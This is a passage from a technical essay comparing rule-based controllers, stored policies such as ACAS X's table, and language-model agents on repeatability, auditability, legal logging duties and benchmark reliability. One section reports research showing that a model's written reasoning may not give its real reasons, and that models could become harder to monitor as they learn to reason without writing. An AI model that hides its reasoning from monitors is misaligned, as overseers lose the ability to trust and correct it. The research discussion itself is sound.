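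OpenAI does at least announce when it will retire a model. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though its table shows three for this GPT-4o version. Cao and colleagues used that version when they compared a model reading Kintsugi's rules with a controller running them. After January, the controller will still run, but nobody will be able to repeat the model's half of the experiment through OpenAI's standard service. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

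### Repeatable inference with the model in place

Most of the variation within a single model version comes from engineering choices that favour speed, and engineers can choose differently. This is the best objection to removing the model because of the second premise.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size. With this *batch-invariant* computation, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, gained a deterministic mode based on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

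Several groups have since tried to make deterministic generation faster. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that one request needing determinism slowed all 11 requests in a batch, from 931 tokens per second to 415. Its system generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system returns to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never had to go back. BlockLock pads each protected request to a fixed shape so that other requests in the batch can't affect its result. On vLLM, another serving program, this added 5.4% to 6.9% to the response time, and every repeated output matched.

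Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) specify in *Vosti* that such systems should produce logits identical to the last bit at every position when the model, deployment set-up, prompt and sampler state are the same, however the server schedules the work or reuses earlier results. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang did not always achieve this. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B all four had mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues' own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They also used automated checkers to prove that it meets the guarantee, assuming the compiler and a few other components work correctly.

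A shop could therefore run an open model on its own hardware, never update it, and have both repeatability and stability. For such a shop, the second premise gives no reason to remove the model. However, the guarantee applies only to one fixed deployment, and Qi and colleagues' version doesn't cover a change of graphics processor. Customers of a hosted model can't get the guarantee because they can't choose the server's software. Some leading models may not accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026).

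### Replaying a past run

A program can replay a run even if the model isn't repeatable, by recording the model's responses. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response under a fingerprint of the full request. When the same request comes up during a replay, the system returns the stored response without calling the model.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recordings to test repairs. In one of its six example failures, an agent took the refund amount from the order number. A developer can run a new version of the refund tool on the recorded model answer to see whether a cap on the amount would have stopped the payment. Twenty full replays of the six failures showed no differences, and one pass took 3.5 milliseconds. A fixed program stood in for the model in these examples, so the result shows that the replay mechanism works, but not how well it works on recordings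 of real agents.

A recording contains only what happened, so it can't show whether the agent would have refunded the cracked kettle 95 days after delivery instead of 45. To find out, an auditor has to call the model again. If the model is hosted, *NovaFabric* (2026) treats a rerun a month later as a new experiment. With the refund desk's rules, the auditor changes 45 to 95 and runs the controller. Rule 1 no longer applies, so the controller refuses the refund under rule 2.

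### What a frozen artifact adds

A frozen artifact gives repeatable results and keeps working when a provider updates or retires a model. The shop can also use it to check what the policy would decide in cases that never occurred. Rerunning it costs almost nothing, so the shop can replay a whole year of requests after every change.

It also lets people compare two versions line by line. For the typing error that turned 30 days into 13 in rule 2, comparing the old and new files shows one changed number. Rerunning last year's requests through both versions shows that the new one refuses unopened items returned between day 14 and day 30 instead of refunding them. It also automatically refuses opened items in working order returned in that period, which used to go to a clerk. Faulty items are unaffected because rule 1 comes first.

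Developers can compare two prompts in the same way and rerun old requests through a repeatable model. But they can't tell from a changed line which decisions it affects, and each rerun requires a model call for every step. If the model has changed, the differences are spread across millions or billions of weights that nobody can read as rules.

The shop has to store the version of the controller along with the version of the rules. Much of Kintsugi's ability to play ALFWorld was in the controller's code, so an update to that code could change the agent's behaviour even if the rule file stayed the same.

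### Clocks, networks and model calls

A repeatable controller can still treat the same request differently on different days, because the state it acts on can change. If the shop added a rule to offer a replacement while the item is in stock, the same message would get a different answer once the item sold out. To replay a decision, the shop must therefore save the state that the controller acted on as well as the customer's message.

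Dependence on the clock is easier to overlook. The refund desk computes "days since delivery" from today's date, so a faulty kettle may qualify for a refund just before midnight but no longer qualify just after. If the program looks up the time in the middle of a rule, the same recorded state can lead to different actions. The program can avoid this by reading the clock once and saving the result in the recorded state.

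The order in which network replies arrive can cause a similar fault. Suppose the desk asks both the courier and the order database for the delivery date and uses whichever answers first. If the two dates differ by a day, the refund may depend on which reply arrives first. Waiting for both and always using the courier's date would fix this. Recording tools don't catch every such case. Chronicle doesn't capture parallel tool calls, and its check counts how often each step ran but doesn't detect a change in their order. A random or time-dependent call that the developer forgot to mark runs again during the replay.

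A bounded model call brings back some of the model's variation. If the refund desk uses a model only to fill in faulty = yes or no, many differences in wording never reach the controller. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, describe this design in general terms. They treat two model results as equivalent if the results agree on the properties that later steps use, and a fixed check decides which results may pass. They also admit that two different results can both pass. At the refund desk, a format check accepts either "yes" or "no".

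A borderline message such as "the lid has never closed properly" could then get one customer a refund on Monday and another a refusal on Tuesday. Saving the extracted value lets the shop replay each decision, but the two customers may still be treated differently. To treat them the same, the shop would need repeatable inference for this one call, or a rule that sends borderline messages to a clerk. When the provider retires the model, the shop will also have to retest its state reader, even if no refund rule has changed.

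## What makes a decision auditable

A repeatable system lets an auditor run an old decision again, but the auditor still has to make sense of it. The third premise is that a person can trace each action to entries in the policy artifact and examine them. People who call a system "auditable" may have any of three abilities in mind:

- *Tracing*: finding out which entries produced a particular action.
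- *Legibility*: predicting what the system will do by reading the artifact.
- *Accountability*: finding out who accepted each entry, and on what evidence.

### Three audits of the refund desk

Suppose the refund desk logs only its outcomes. Anyone can read its three rules and predict its decisions, so the desk is legible. But an auditor who finds the entry "refunded" can't tell whether the desk applied rule 1, for faulty items, or rule 3, for unopened ones.

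Now suppose the desk writes full traces, but the shop has added exceptions for batteries, gifts and holiday sales until there are 4,000 rules. Every decision still has a short trace, such as "rule 2,317 applied". But the controller stops at the first rule that fits, so this trace also means that none of the 2,316 earlier rules fit. To predict the next decision, a reader might have to check every rule's conditions.

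The typing error that changed 30 days to 13 leaves both the trace and the rules easy to read, but neither shows who typed the 13 or whether anyone approved it. To record this, the shop needs a history of changes, like the layer in which Kintsugi stores past edits with their evidence. Conversely, a shop could have a signed approval, backed by thorough tests, for a neural network that nobody can read.

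Even a good trace goes back only as far as the state. If a model filled in the state wrongly, the auditor can find the mistake only by checking the state against the customer's message.

### How ACAS X gets its table

A harder case comes from aviation, where regulators accepted a stored policy that investigators can trace but nobody can read. The policy is part of ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which advises pilots in the last minute before a possible collision, for example to climb or descend. Its predecessor, TCAS, is required on large passenger aircraft and follows if-then rules. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft, chooses up or down, and then picks the mildest advisory that keeps them far enough apart.

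Being able to read each TCAS rule doesn't let people predict what the whole set will do. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that any change to the rules can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to foresee. Even small changes require extensive analysis. XCON, which grew to thousands of rules, had similar trouble.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers don't fill in the table themselves. They describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts:

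- The states. In the version for airliners, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time τ until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
- The actions, which are the possible advisories, including none.
- The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s. They allow for random movements by the other aircraft and for pilots who react late.
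- The rewards R(s, a). A collision carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one, because needless alerts distract pilots and cost the system their trust.

A program then computes the value of each action in each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a now and the best actions afterwards. The program starts at τ = 0 and works backwards, so it has already computed the values on the right-hand side.

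With invented numbers, let a collision cost 1,000 and an advisory cost 1. In one state just before a possible collision, the chance of colliding is 50% without an advisory and 10% if the pilot climbs:

Q(none) = 0.5 × (−1,000) = −500

Q(climb) = −1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −101

The system advises a climb. In another state, the risk is 0.05% without an advisory and zero with a climb. The value is −0.5 for no advisory and −1 for a climb, so the system issues no advisory, which leaves a small risk but avoids a needless alert.

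### What an investigator can and can't see

In flight, the sensors don't give an exact state, so ACAS X works with a *belief*, a set of possible states with a probability b(s) for each. It looks up the values for those states, interpolating between table entries where necessary, and averages them. It then adds costs c(a) for requirements that didn't fit into the table. These discourage a descent close to the ground, for example, or a manoeuvre that conflicts with the other aircraft's. The chosen advisory is the action a that maximises

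Σ_s b(s) · Q(s, a) − c(a)

The calculation is ordinary arithmetic, so the same belief, table and added costs always give the same advisory. An investigator with those inputs can list every table entry that contributed and its weight. ACAS X also broadcasts information about each manoeuvre it advises and the other aircraft involved. Regulators and researchers collect this information to look for problems.

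However, the trace consists of numbers such as −101 and −500. It shows that climbing scored higher, but to learn why, the investigator has to examine the probabilities and penalties the program used to compute the scores. The whole table is also too large for anyone to read. With a hypothetical grid of 20 values for each of the five state variables, and nine possible advisories, it would hold 20^5 × 9 = 28.8 million numbers, which would take 333 days to read nonstop at one number a second.

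Engineers can plot slices of the table instead, and the plots sometimes contain surprises. In one region where a collision is imminent, the best action is to issue no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent the collision and an alert still incurs a penalty. A pilot would hardly expect this. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) reports this behaviour in a policy modelled on an early prototype, and overrides it by reusing the advisory for τ = 6 whenever less time remains.

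The description of the problem is much easier to read than the table. A pilots' union can dispute the penalty for reversing an advisory without looking at any of the table's entries. The description shows what the designers wanted, but readers still need simulations to find out what the system will do. The developers themselves spent 15 months alternating between simulating ACAS X and adjusting it.

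Accountability also applies to the table as a whole. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers reviewed the whole system instead of approving individual numbers. They used simulated encounters, 279 scripted encounters in test flights and a nine-month trial in normal operations. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X prototypes had outperformed TCAS in simulation on both safety and alert rates. The committees gave up readable rules for a policy with better results, which suggests that a policy doesn't always have to be readable to be approved. However, few organisations that deploy an AI agent could afford this much testing.

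### Proofs about tables and networks

*Formal verification* can examine an artifact that is too large to read. It checks one precise property in every state of a mathematical model. For example, the refund desk's owner might check whether the rules ever refund an opened item that works. If deliveries go back at most 365 days, there are 366 × 2 × 2 = 1,464 possible states, and a short program can try them all and find no such refund.

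Aircraft move continuously, so nobody can list all their states. Instead, researchers define a region in which an advisory is safe. They then prove that no collision occurs if an encounter starts in that region and the system issues only advisories that are safe by this definition. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates this result and notes that the proofs depend on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

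A theorem of this kind can't be used to judge the real table until someone compares the two. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin et al., 2015) made this comparison for a version then in development and reported cases in which the system's advice conflicted with the safety theorem. Reading the table would be unlikely to have exposed them. Each conflict gives the engineers a specific case to examine. It doesn't prove that the table is badly made, because the optimisation weighs outcomes by their probability, while the theorem covers every outcome its assumptions allow.

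Large tables are also hard to store on certified aircraft hardware, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, gives turning advice as well, and its horizontal state has seven variables, which makes 1.28 billion states on the same invented grid. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. This cut storage by a factor of 1,000, and the networks also improved safety and efficiency in simulation.

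Using a network instead of a table loses part of the trace, because a network has no separate entry for each encounter and the same weights help to produce the advice for many of them. Verification tools can still check a network for specific faults, such as whether it ever advises a descent towards an aircraft directly below. The networks have not replaced the approved tables, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the open-source versions that researchers use in certification studies as proofs of concept. They are a warning for the claim about stored policies, since a system can run without a language model and still give an auditor only weights to examine.

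### Extracting a readable policy from a network

Other researchers have gone in the opposite direction and turned neural networks into something people can read. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced a well-known method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It trains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, to imitate a network:

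1. The network plays the game, and the program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays, and the network labels the states that the tree reaches with the action it would have taken.
4. The program adds these examples to the rest, fits a new tree and repeats.

Step 3 matters because an imperfect tree soon ends up in states that the network never visited. VIPER also weights each state by V(s) − min_a Q(s, a), the gap between the network's expected result and the result of the worst possible action. The tree has few branches, and the weighting concentrates them on states where a mistake could do the most harm.

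VIPER's trees matched the original networks on a simplified version of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole, and the researchers proved properties of the trees, such as stability. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracted short driving programs for a simulated racing car. These programs could steer more smoothly than the networks and transfer more easily to new environments. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presented a method for extracting programs that people could also edit.

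Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tested the general idea on a much larger scale. They extracted about 40,000 small policies for simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. To compare them fairly, they rewrote each policy as plain Python code that performs its operations one after another, then measured the code's size in bytes and how long it took to choose an action.

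Time corresponds roughly to tracing, the work of following a single decision, and size to legibility, the work of reading the whole policy. Trees did well on time because a decision follows only one path through the tree, but a small network could beat a tree on size.

No type of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. A small network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, whereas a tree did best at Pong. Simpler policies didn't always score lower, and in Pong some simplicity even seemed necessary to win. But in Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 numbers, none of the extracted policies reached the score that counted as solving it. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be. This suggests that a simple policy is more likely to work for an office task with a handful of relevant facts than for one in which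 almost anything in a long message might matter.

No people took part in the study, so it doesn't show that anyone understood the policies. Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas or networks. Only the time measure agrees with those studies, while the size measure fits a different argument, that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree. Neither measure captures whether the contents mean anything to a reader. For example, one of their formulas multiplies a car's speed by −30.830, which takes only a few bytes, but a reader can't tell from the formula why the number isn't −20.

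The tree's trace is an exact account of the decision if the developers deploy the tree itself. If they keep the network and use the tree only to explain it, the two can disagree, and the explanation is then wrong. On the robot tasks and Atari games, the extracted policies performed worse than the networks on average, so disagreements there are probably common.

### A model's written reasoning

A language-model agent can leave a record that is much easier to read than any of these. Before it acts, it often writes out its reasoning, known as its *chain of thought*. At the refund desk, it might write, "The customer opened the kettle, but the lid arrived cracked, so the 90-day rule applies." Someone who doesn't know the system can follow this. The text may also reveal a purpose, which a rule trace can't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies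 and institutes, calls such text a unique opportunity to spot an intent to misbehave, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

A model generates both the action and its explanation, and nothing ensures that the explanation gives the real reason for the action. The model may cite the 90-day rule when the customer's angry tone influenced its decision, and a reader can't tell from the text alone. A controller's trace, by contrast, records the rule whose code ran.

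How much this matters depends on whether models can reason without writing and whether they can control what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote. But by November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that some kinds of training can increase their control over the text. Its researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

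The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, has found the same trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

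These tests mostly concern models that might try to get around their overseers, which is very different from deciding refunds. Checking a refund is also easier than detecting a hidden plan, because an auditor can compare the decision with the shop's written policy. Still, the trend weakens written reasoning as evidence of why a model acted. A shop that relies on written reasoning for audits would have to retest, with each new model, whether it still matches the decisions.

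### A ledger around the model

A developer can also keep the model and record its actions from outside. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose actions. An ordinary program, the "meta-agent", checks each proposal against fixed conditions and is the only part that can change anything. It records each decision as exactly one entry in a *ledger*, a log it can add to but not delete from. If it refuses a proposal, the entry names the condition that the action would have broken.

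In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it by $5,000. Agents that have access only to their own accounts could both go ahead, whereas the meta-agent checks the total and refuses the second purchase. Sterling proves that the conditions always hold and that the ledger records every decision, even if an agent hallucinates or an attacker manipulates it. The proofs don't show that the conditions correctly express the real policy.

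A ledger shows why the system permitted an action, but not why the agent proposed it. Suppose a model runs a shop's refund desk under one condition, that no refund exceeds the purchase price. If it refunds one customer's opened headphones and refuses another customer with the same complaint, the ledger records that the refund was permitted, but not why the model treated the two customers differently. The shop could add conditions until only the correct decision passes for each request, but it would then have written a complete refund policy, which an ordinary controller could run without the model.

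A ledger is most useful where many actions are acceptable and a few would be disastrous. It also suits work that nobody can reduce to rules, such as drafting a reply to a complaint. The ledger can also record a controller's traces, which could otherwise disappear if someone edits the file.

### What the law asks for

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes and to monitor the system in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

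These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

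Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, which is a much weaker requirement than legibility. A language-model agent with good logs could probably comply, so the duty alone gives developers little reason to switch to rules. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs aren't enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor handovers. At the refund desk, the controller's trace ends with "sent to clerk", so it won't show whether the clerk then decides unfairly.

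The Act may still apply to a stored policy that consists of rules. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, an introductory passage that guides how courts read the definition, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". If a clerk writes the three refund rules by hand, the system fits this exclusion. Rules that a language model drafted don't clearly fit, even if a person approved each one, because of the word "solely". A developer could reply that the finished controller only applies rules and infers nothing. Until courts or regulators settle the point, a developer in a high-risk field would be unwise to count on the exclusion.

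Some laws also require reasons for individual decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act, as published in 2024, lets people ask for an explanation of the main elements of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is more specific. A lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

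A small rule base suits a lender's duty to give specific, accurate reasons for refusing an applicant. If a rule refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, the trace contains the reason. A table like ACAS X's would yield only a score, and the lender would need further analysis to find which facts lowered it. A language model can easily write a specific reason, but the lender would struggle to show that it was the actual basis for the decision.

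Even a rule base can leave an incomplete record, because a controller that stops at the first matching rule records only one reason. Suppose an applicant has too much debt and has also been in a job for too short a time, but the trace records only the debt. The applicant pays it off and applies again, and the lender refuses again, this time because of the job. To give all the principal reasons at once, the lender's program has to test every refusal rule, even after one has matched.

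## Whether execution is more reliable than asking a model

A lender can give an accurate reason for every refusal and still refuse the wrong people. The fourth premise is that the controller's decisions are at least as good as a model's. Whether this is true depends on which model the controller is compared with and how one counts mistakes.

### Three measures of reliability

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of attempts that succeed. A stricter one, pass^k, is the share of tasks on which k separate attempts all succeed. If an agent solves task t with probability p_t, then pass^k is the average of p_t^k over all tasks. The third measure is whether failures occur on random attempts or always on the same tasks.

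Suppose a language model fails at random on 5% of attempts, whatever the task, and a controller always fails on the same 5% of tasks. Both succeed in 95% of attempts. But the model's pass^3, the chance of succeeding on all three attempts at a task, is 0.95^3 ≈ 86%, while the controller's is 95%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate alone can't distinguish these two systems. They score consistency separately, as the average of (2p_t − 1)^2, where p_t is the agent's success rate on task t. A task scores 0 if the agent solves it half the time and 1 if the agent always or never solves it, so a controller could fail every task and still be perfectly consistent. Across 15 models, they found that reliability had improved much less than success rates.

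### Solving the decisions once

*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) directly compares a controller with the models it might replace. Its design, the *Bellman language model*, falls back on a model for turns the controller can't handle. A standard algorithm computes the controller's choices from estimated probabilities and stated costs, as for ACAS X, whereas in Kintsugi a model wrote the rules that choose each action.

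Their main test is the telecom part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent helps customers whose phones don't work by looking up their accounts and asking them to check settings. In a simplified version, a customer can't send picture messages, and only three things can be wrong. The customer may be abroad with roaming off, the phone may be in airplane mode, or its network setting may allow only 2G. Vatsa and Eiers build the policy in four steps:

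1. *Read.* Simple text-matching rules turn past conversations into states. A sentence about a trip to France becomes the fact that the customer is abroad.
2. *Estimate.* A program counts how often each fault occurred and how many customer turns each check took.
3. *Solve.* An algorithm finds the policy with the lowest expected cost, before any new conversation starts.
4. *Execute.* The controller reads each new message into the state and sends the next move.

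Eight past cases give these estimates:

| Check | Probability of the fault | Turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and roaming | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Network setting | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The solved policy makes the checks in order of probability per turn, so it asks about travel first and the network setting last. A conversation ends when the customer's last fault is gone. Four of the eight customers have the network fault, so each needs all four turns. Three have only the roaming fault and need one turn each, and the remaining customer needs two:

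4 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 21 turns

The other five orders take between 22 and 30 turns. If the travel question came last, for example, the three customers with only the roaming fault would need four turns each instead of one. Sorting by probability per turn is guaranteed to give the best order only when a customer has a single fault, but here it also works with several faults.

The real controller chooses among 14 checks, which the benchmark's troubleshooting guide divides into three stages. Its state records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix, and the next check to make. If the state determines what to send, the controller sends a prepared message or calls a tool. Otherwise the model writes that turn, and then the controller takes over. The controller also stops the model, up to three times per conversation, from handing a customer to a human while useful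 checks remain.

This approach is worthwhile only if the same states recur. In 1,721 training conversations, the agents wrote 18,254 different messages, but the controller's state took only 69 values, and no new values appeared in the last 179 conversations. Two of 965 test conversations reached a new state. The state reader can still assign the wrong familiar state. On 95.7% of turns, it correctly identified whether the problem was fixed. Most of its errors labeled a failure as a success.

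### Phone support with and without a model

Vatsa and Eiers froze each controller before drawing its test tasks at random, and they published their analysis plan before seeing any results. This is a much cleaner test than Kintsugi's, whose rules were developed on the same games used to score them. In the second of three main test sets, 114 customers couldn't send picture messages. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, or Claude Opus 5.5.

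| Agent | Tasks solved (of 114) | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, no model | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen alone, with thinking | 62 | 18.7 |
| Qwen with the list of checks in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with the list and all prepared messages | 99 | 19.4 |
| Qwen with thinking and the list of checks | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller, Qwen as fallback | 102 | 4.9 |
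| Controller, Qwen with thinking as fallback | 112 | 0.76 |
| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| Controller, Opus as fallback | 113 | 0.61 |

With the model removed completely, the controller could only send a fixed request to describe the phone's screen when it couldn't interpret an answer. It solved 59 more tasks than Qwen and 21 fewer than Opus, so the fourth premise holds here against the weaker model but not the stronger one.

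With Opus as the fallback, the controller did slightly better than Opus alone on all three test sets (114 against 111, 113 against 111 and 112 against 110). These margins are too small to show that the combination is more reliable, but they suggest that the controller can make nearly all the decisions without worsening the results.

In 76 of its 83 failures, Qwen handed the customer to a human when the controller would still have had a step to try. The order of the checks made little difference. With Qwen as its fallback, the controller solved 97 tasks using a random order and 102 using the optimised order. A plain program that worked through the whole list would probably have done about as well, so in telecom the benefit comes more from continuing through the checks than from the optimisation the design is named after.

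The size of Qwen's deficit depends on which model plays the customer. Qwen with thinking solved 62 of the 114 tasks when Qwen also played the customer, as in the main tests, and 103 when Opus did. Real customers may behave differently from either model and probably vary more.

Vatsa and Eiers also built three versions of the controller, correcting the problems that each test exposed before building the next. With Qwen as the fallback, failures fell from 20 to 12 to 5 per 114 tasks. The first two versions missed their targets for approaching Opus's performance, and the third came within one task of Opus. Each version was tested on new tasks, so the last result was not fitted to its own test. But all the tasks came from one generator with 19 types of fault, so two rounds of corrections on similar tasks had prepared the third version well.

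### Telling the model what to do

Most of the gain in accuracy came from having a good procedure, whether the model or the controller carried it out. Qwen with thinking solved 103 tasks when its prompt included the list of checks, compared with 112 when the controller executed the solved policy and Qwen only filled the gaps. With Opus as the customer, Qwen with thinking and the list solved all 114. In Kintsugi's fixed-knowledge comparison, the model also came close to the controller once it could look up the rules.

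Execution made a larger difference to the number of model calls, which fell from 19.5 to 0.76 per conversation. Before the prompt tests had finished, Vatsa and Eiers committed in writing that, if prompting did well, they would present their work mainly as a way to reduce cost, and they did so.

Training is another way to teach a model the procedure. Vatsa and Eiers fine-tuned Qwen on 207 conversations in which Opus had solved the problem. On the third test set, this raised Qwen's score from 31 to 100 of 114, while the controller solved 109 with the original Qwen as its fallback. The fine-tuned model still needed 17.6 calls per conversation, compared with 1.5 for the controller.

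A model can also estimate probabilities well and still choose worse actions than its estimates support. Vatsa and Eiers tested this in a small simulated coding task with 46 states, where they could compute the expected completion time for every policy. A policy computed from Opus's probability estimates took 29.9 minutes per task, the same as one computed from the true probabilities. When Opus chose each move itself, tasks took 33.0 minutes. An earlier model that reasoned before each move took 32.2 minutes. Claude designed the simulation, including its list of states, so the experiment shows how well models handle a well-posed problem, and finding the right states may be harder.

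### Three attempts at faults missing from the data

In another telecom test, each of 60 tasks contained a type of fault absent from the training data. Opus played the customer, and the plan was for each agent to try every task three times.

Qwen alone succeeded in 67.2% of its attempts but solved only 40.0% of the tasks all three times. With the controller, it succeeded in 97.8% of attempts and solved 93.3% of tasks all three times. The controller with Opus as the fallback succeeded in all 180 attempts. Opus alone succeeded in all 41 attempts that Vatsa and Eiers ran before stopping to save money. By the rule of three, even a run of 60 different tasks without a failure is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%, so this test can't show which of the two systems that used Opus is more reliable.

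A model's errors can also partly repeat between attempts. Qwen's pass^3 was 40%. It would have been about 30% (0.672^3) if failures had been equally likely on every task and independent between attempts, and 67.2% if Qwen had always failed on the same tasks.

These faults were new to the data, but the troubleshooting guide already contained checks for them, and the controller put those checks last. The test is therefore little evidence of how the controller would handle a fault that nobody has written a check for.

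### Stock orders, failed tests and code repairs

In InventoryBench, an agent decides how much stock to order in each period without knowing future demand or delivery times. A controller that made no model calls scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. On 60 randomly chosen instances, it scored 0.598, compared with 0.560 for Opus using the benchmark's best published strategy. A controller without model calls can therefore beat a strong model when the task is a numerical decision with no messages to interpret. The lead may be somewhat overstated, because Vatsa and Eiers developed parts of the controller while looking at results on the whole benchmark.

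Vatsa and Eiers got no clear result for failed software tests at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. When a test fails, either a code change broke something or the test is one that sometimes fails when nothing is broken. The controller can rerun the test, pay a model to read the error log, dismiss the failure, undo the change or call a person. On the 169 failures with complete records, its decisions cost $14.16 per failure. A simple rule, "rerun once, then call a person", cost $13.23, and Qwen's decisions cost the same when it was given the controller's prices and probabilities. The gap between the controller and the rule is within the margin of error. The controller looked cheaper when a simulation filled in missing outcomes, but Vatsa and Eiers don't count this as evidence, because a simulation can share the controller's assumptions.

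Execution helped least with repairs to SymPy, a mathematics library. The state determined only 15 to 22% of the coding agent's turns, mostly reruns of tests the agent had already written. The best version of the controller succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts and the agent alone in 14, but the difference is not significant. A simple rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test also succeeded in 19. On two retail benchmarks, where the agent alone already solved most tasks, the controllers gained nothing.

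### Errors that repeat

The main objection to a controller is that its errors recur. Take the two systems from the start, the model that fails at random on 5% of attempts and the controller that always fails on the same 5% of tasks. Suppose each handles 10,000 requests and tries again whenever it fails:

| Attempts allowed | Requests the model still gets wrong | Requests the controller still gets wrong |
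|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 500 |
| 3 | about 1 | 500 |

However, a system can retry a request only if it detects the failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline agent in τ²-bench. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final booking data were wrong but no tool had reported an error. If the same share of the model's 500 failures went undetected, the system would retry only 110 of them, and about 396 requests would stay wrong.

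For a single yes-or-no decision, such as a refund, a shop could instead ask the model three times before acting and go with the majority. The majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

or in about 73 of the 10,000 requests. This works without detecting any errors, but it assumes that they are independent. Real models fall well short of that. The airline agent, which used the small model gpt-4o-mini, succeeded in 29.6% of attempts. If its results had been purely random, it would have solved 0.2% of tasks five times out of five, but it solved 8.0%. Retries and votes therefore help less than the calculation suggests.

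One advantage of a repeated error is that developers can reproduce it and correct it for every future case. In telecom, such corrections quickly reduced failures from 20 to 5.

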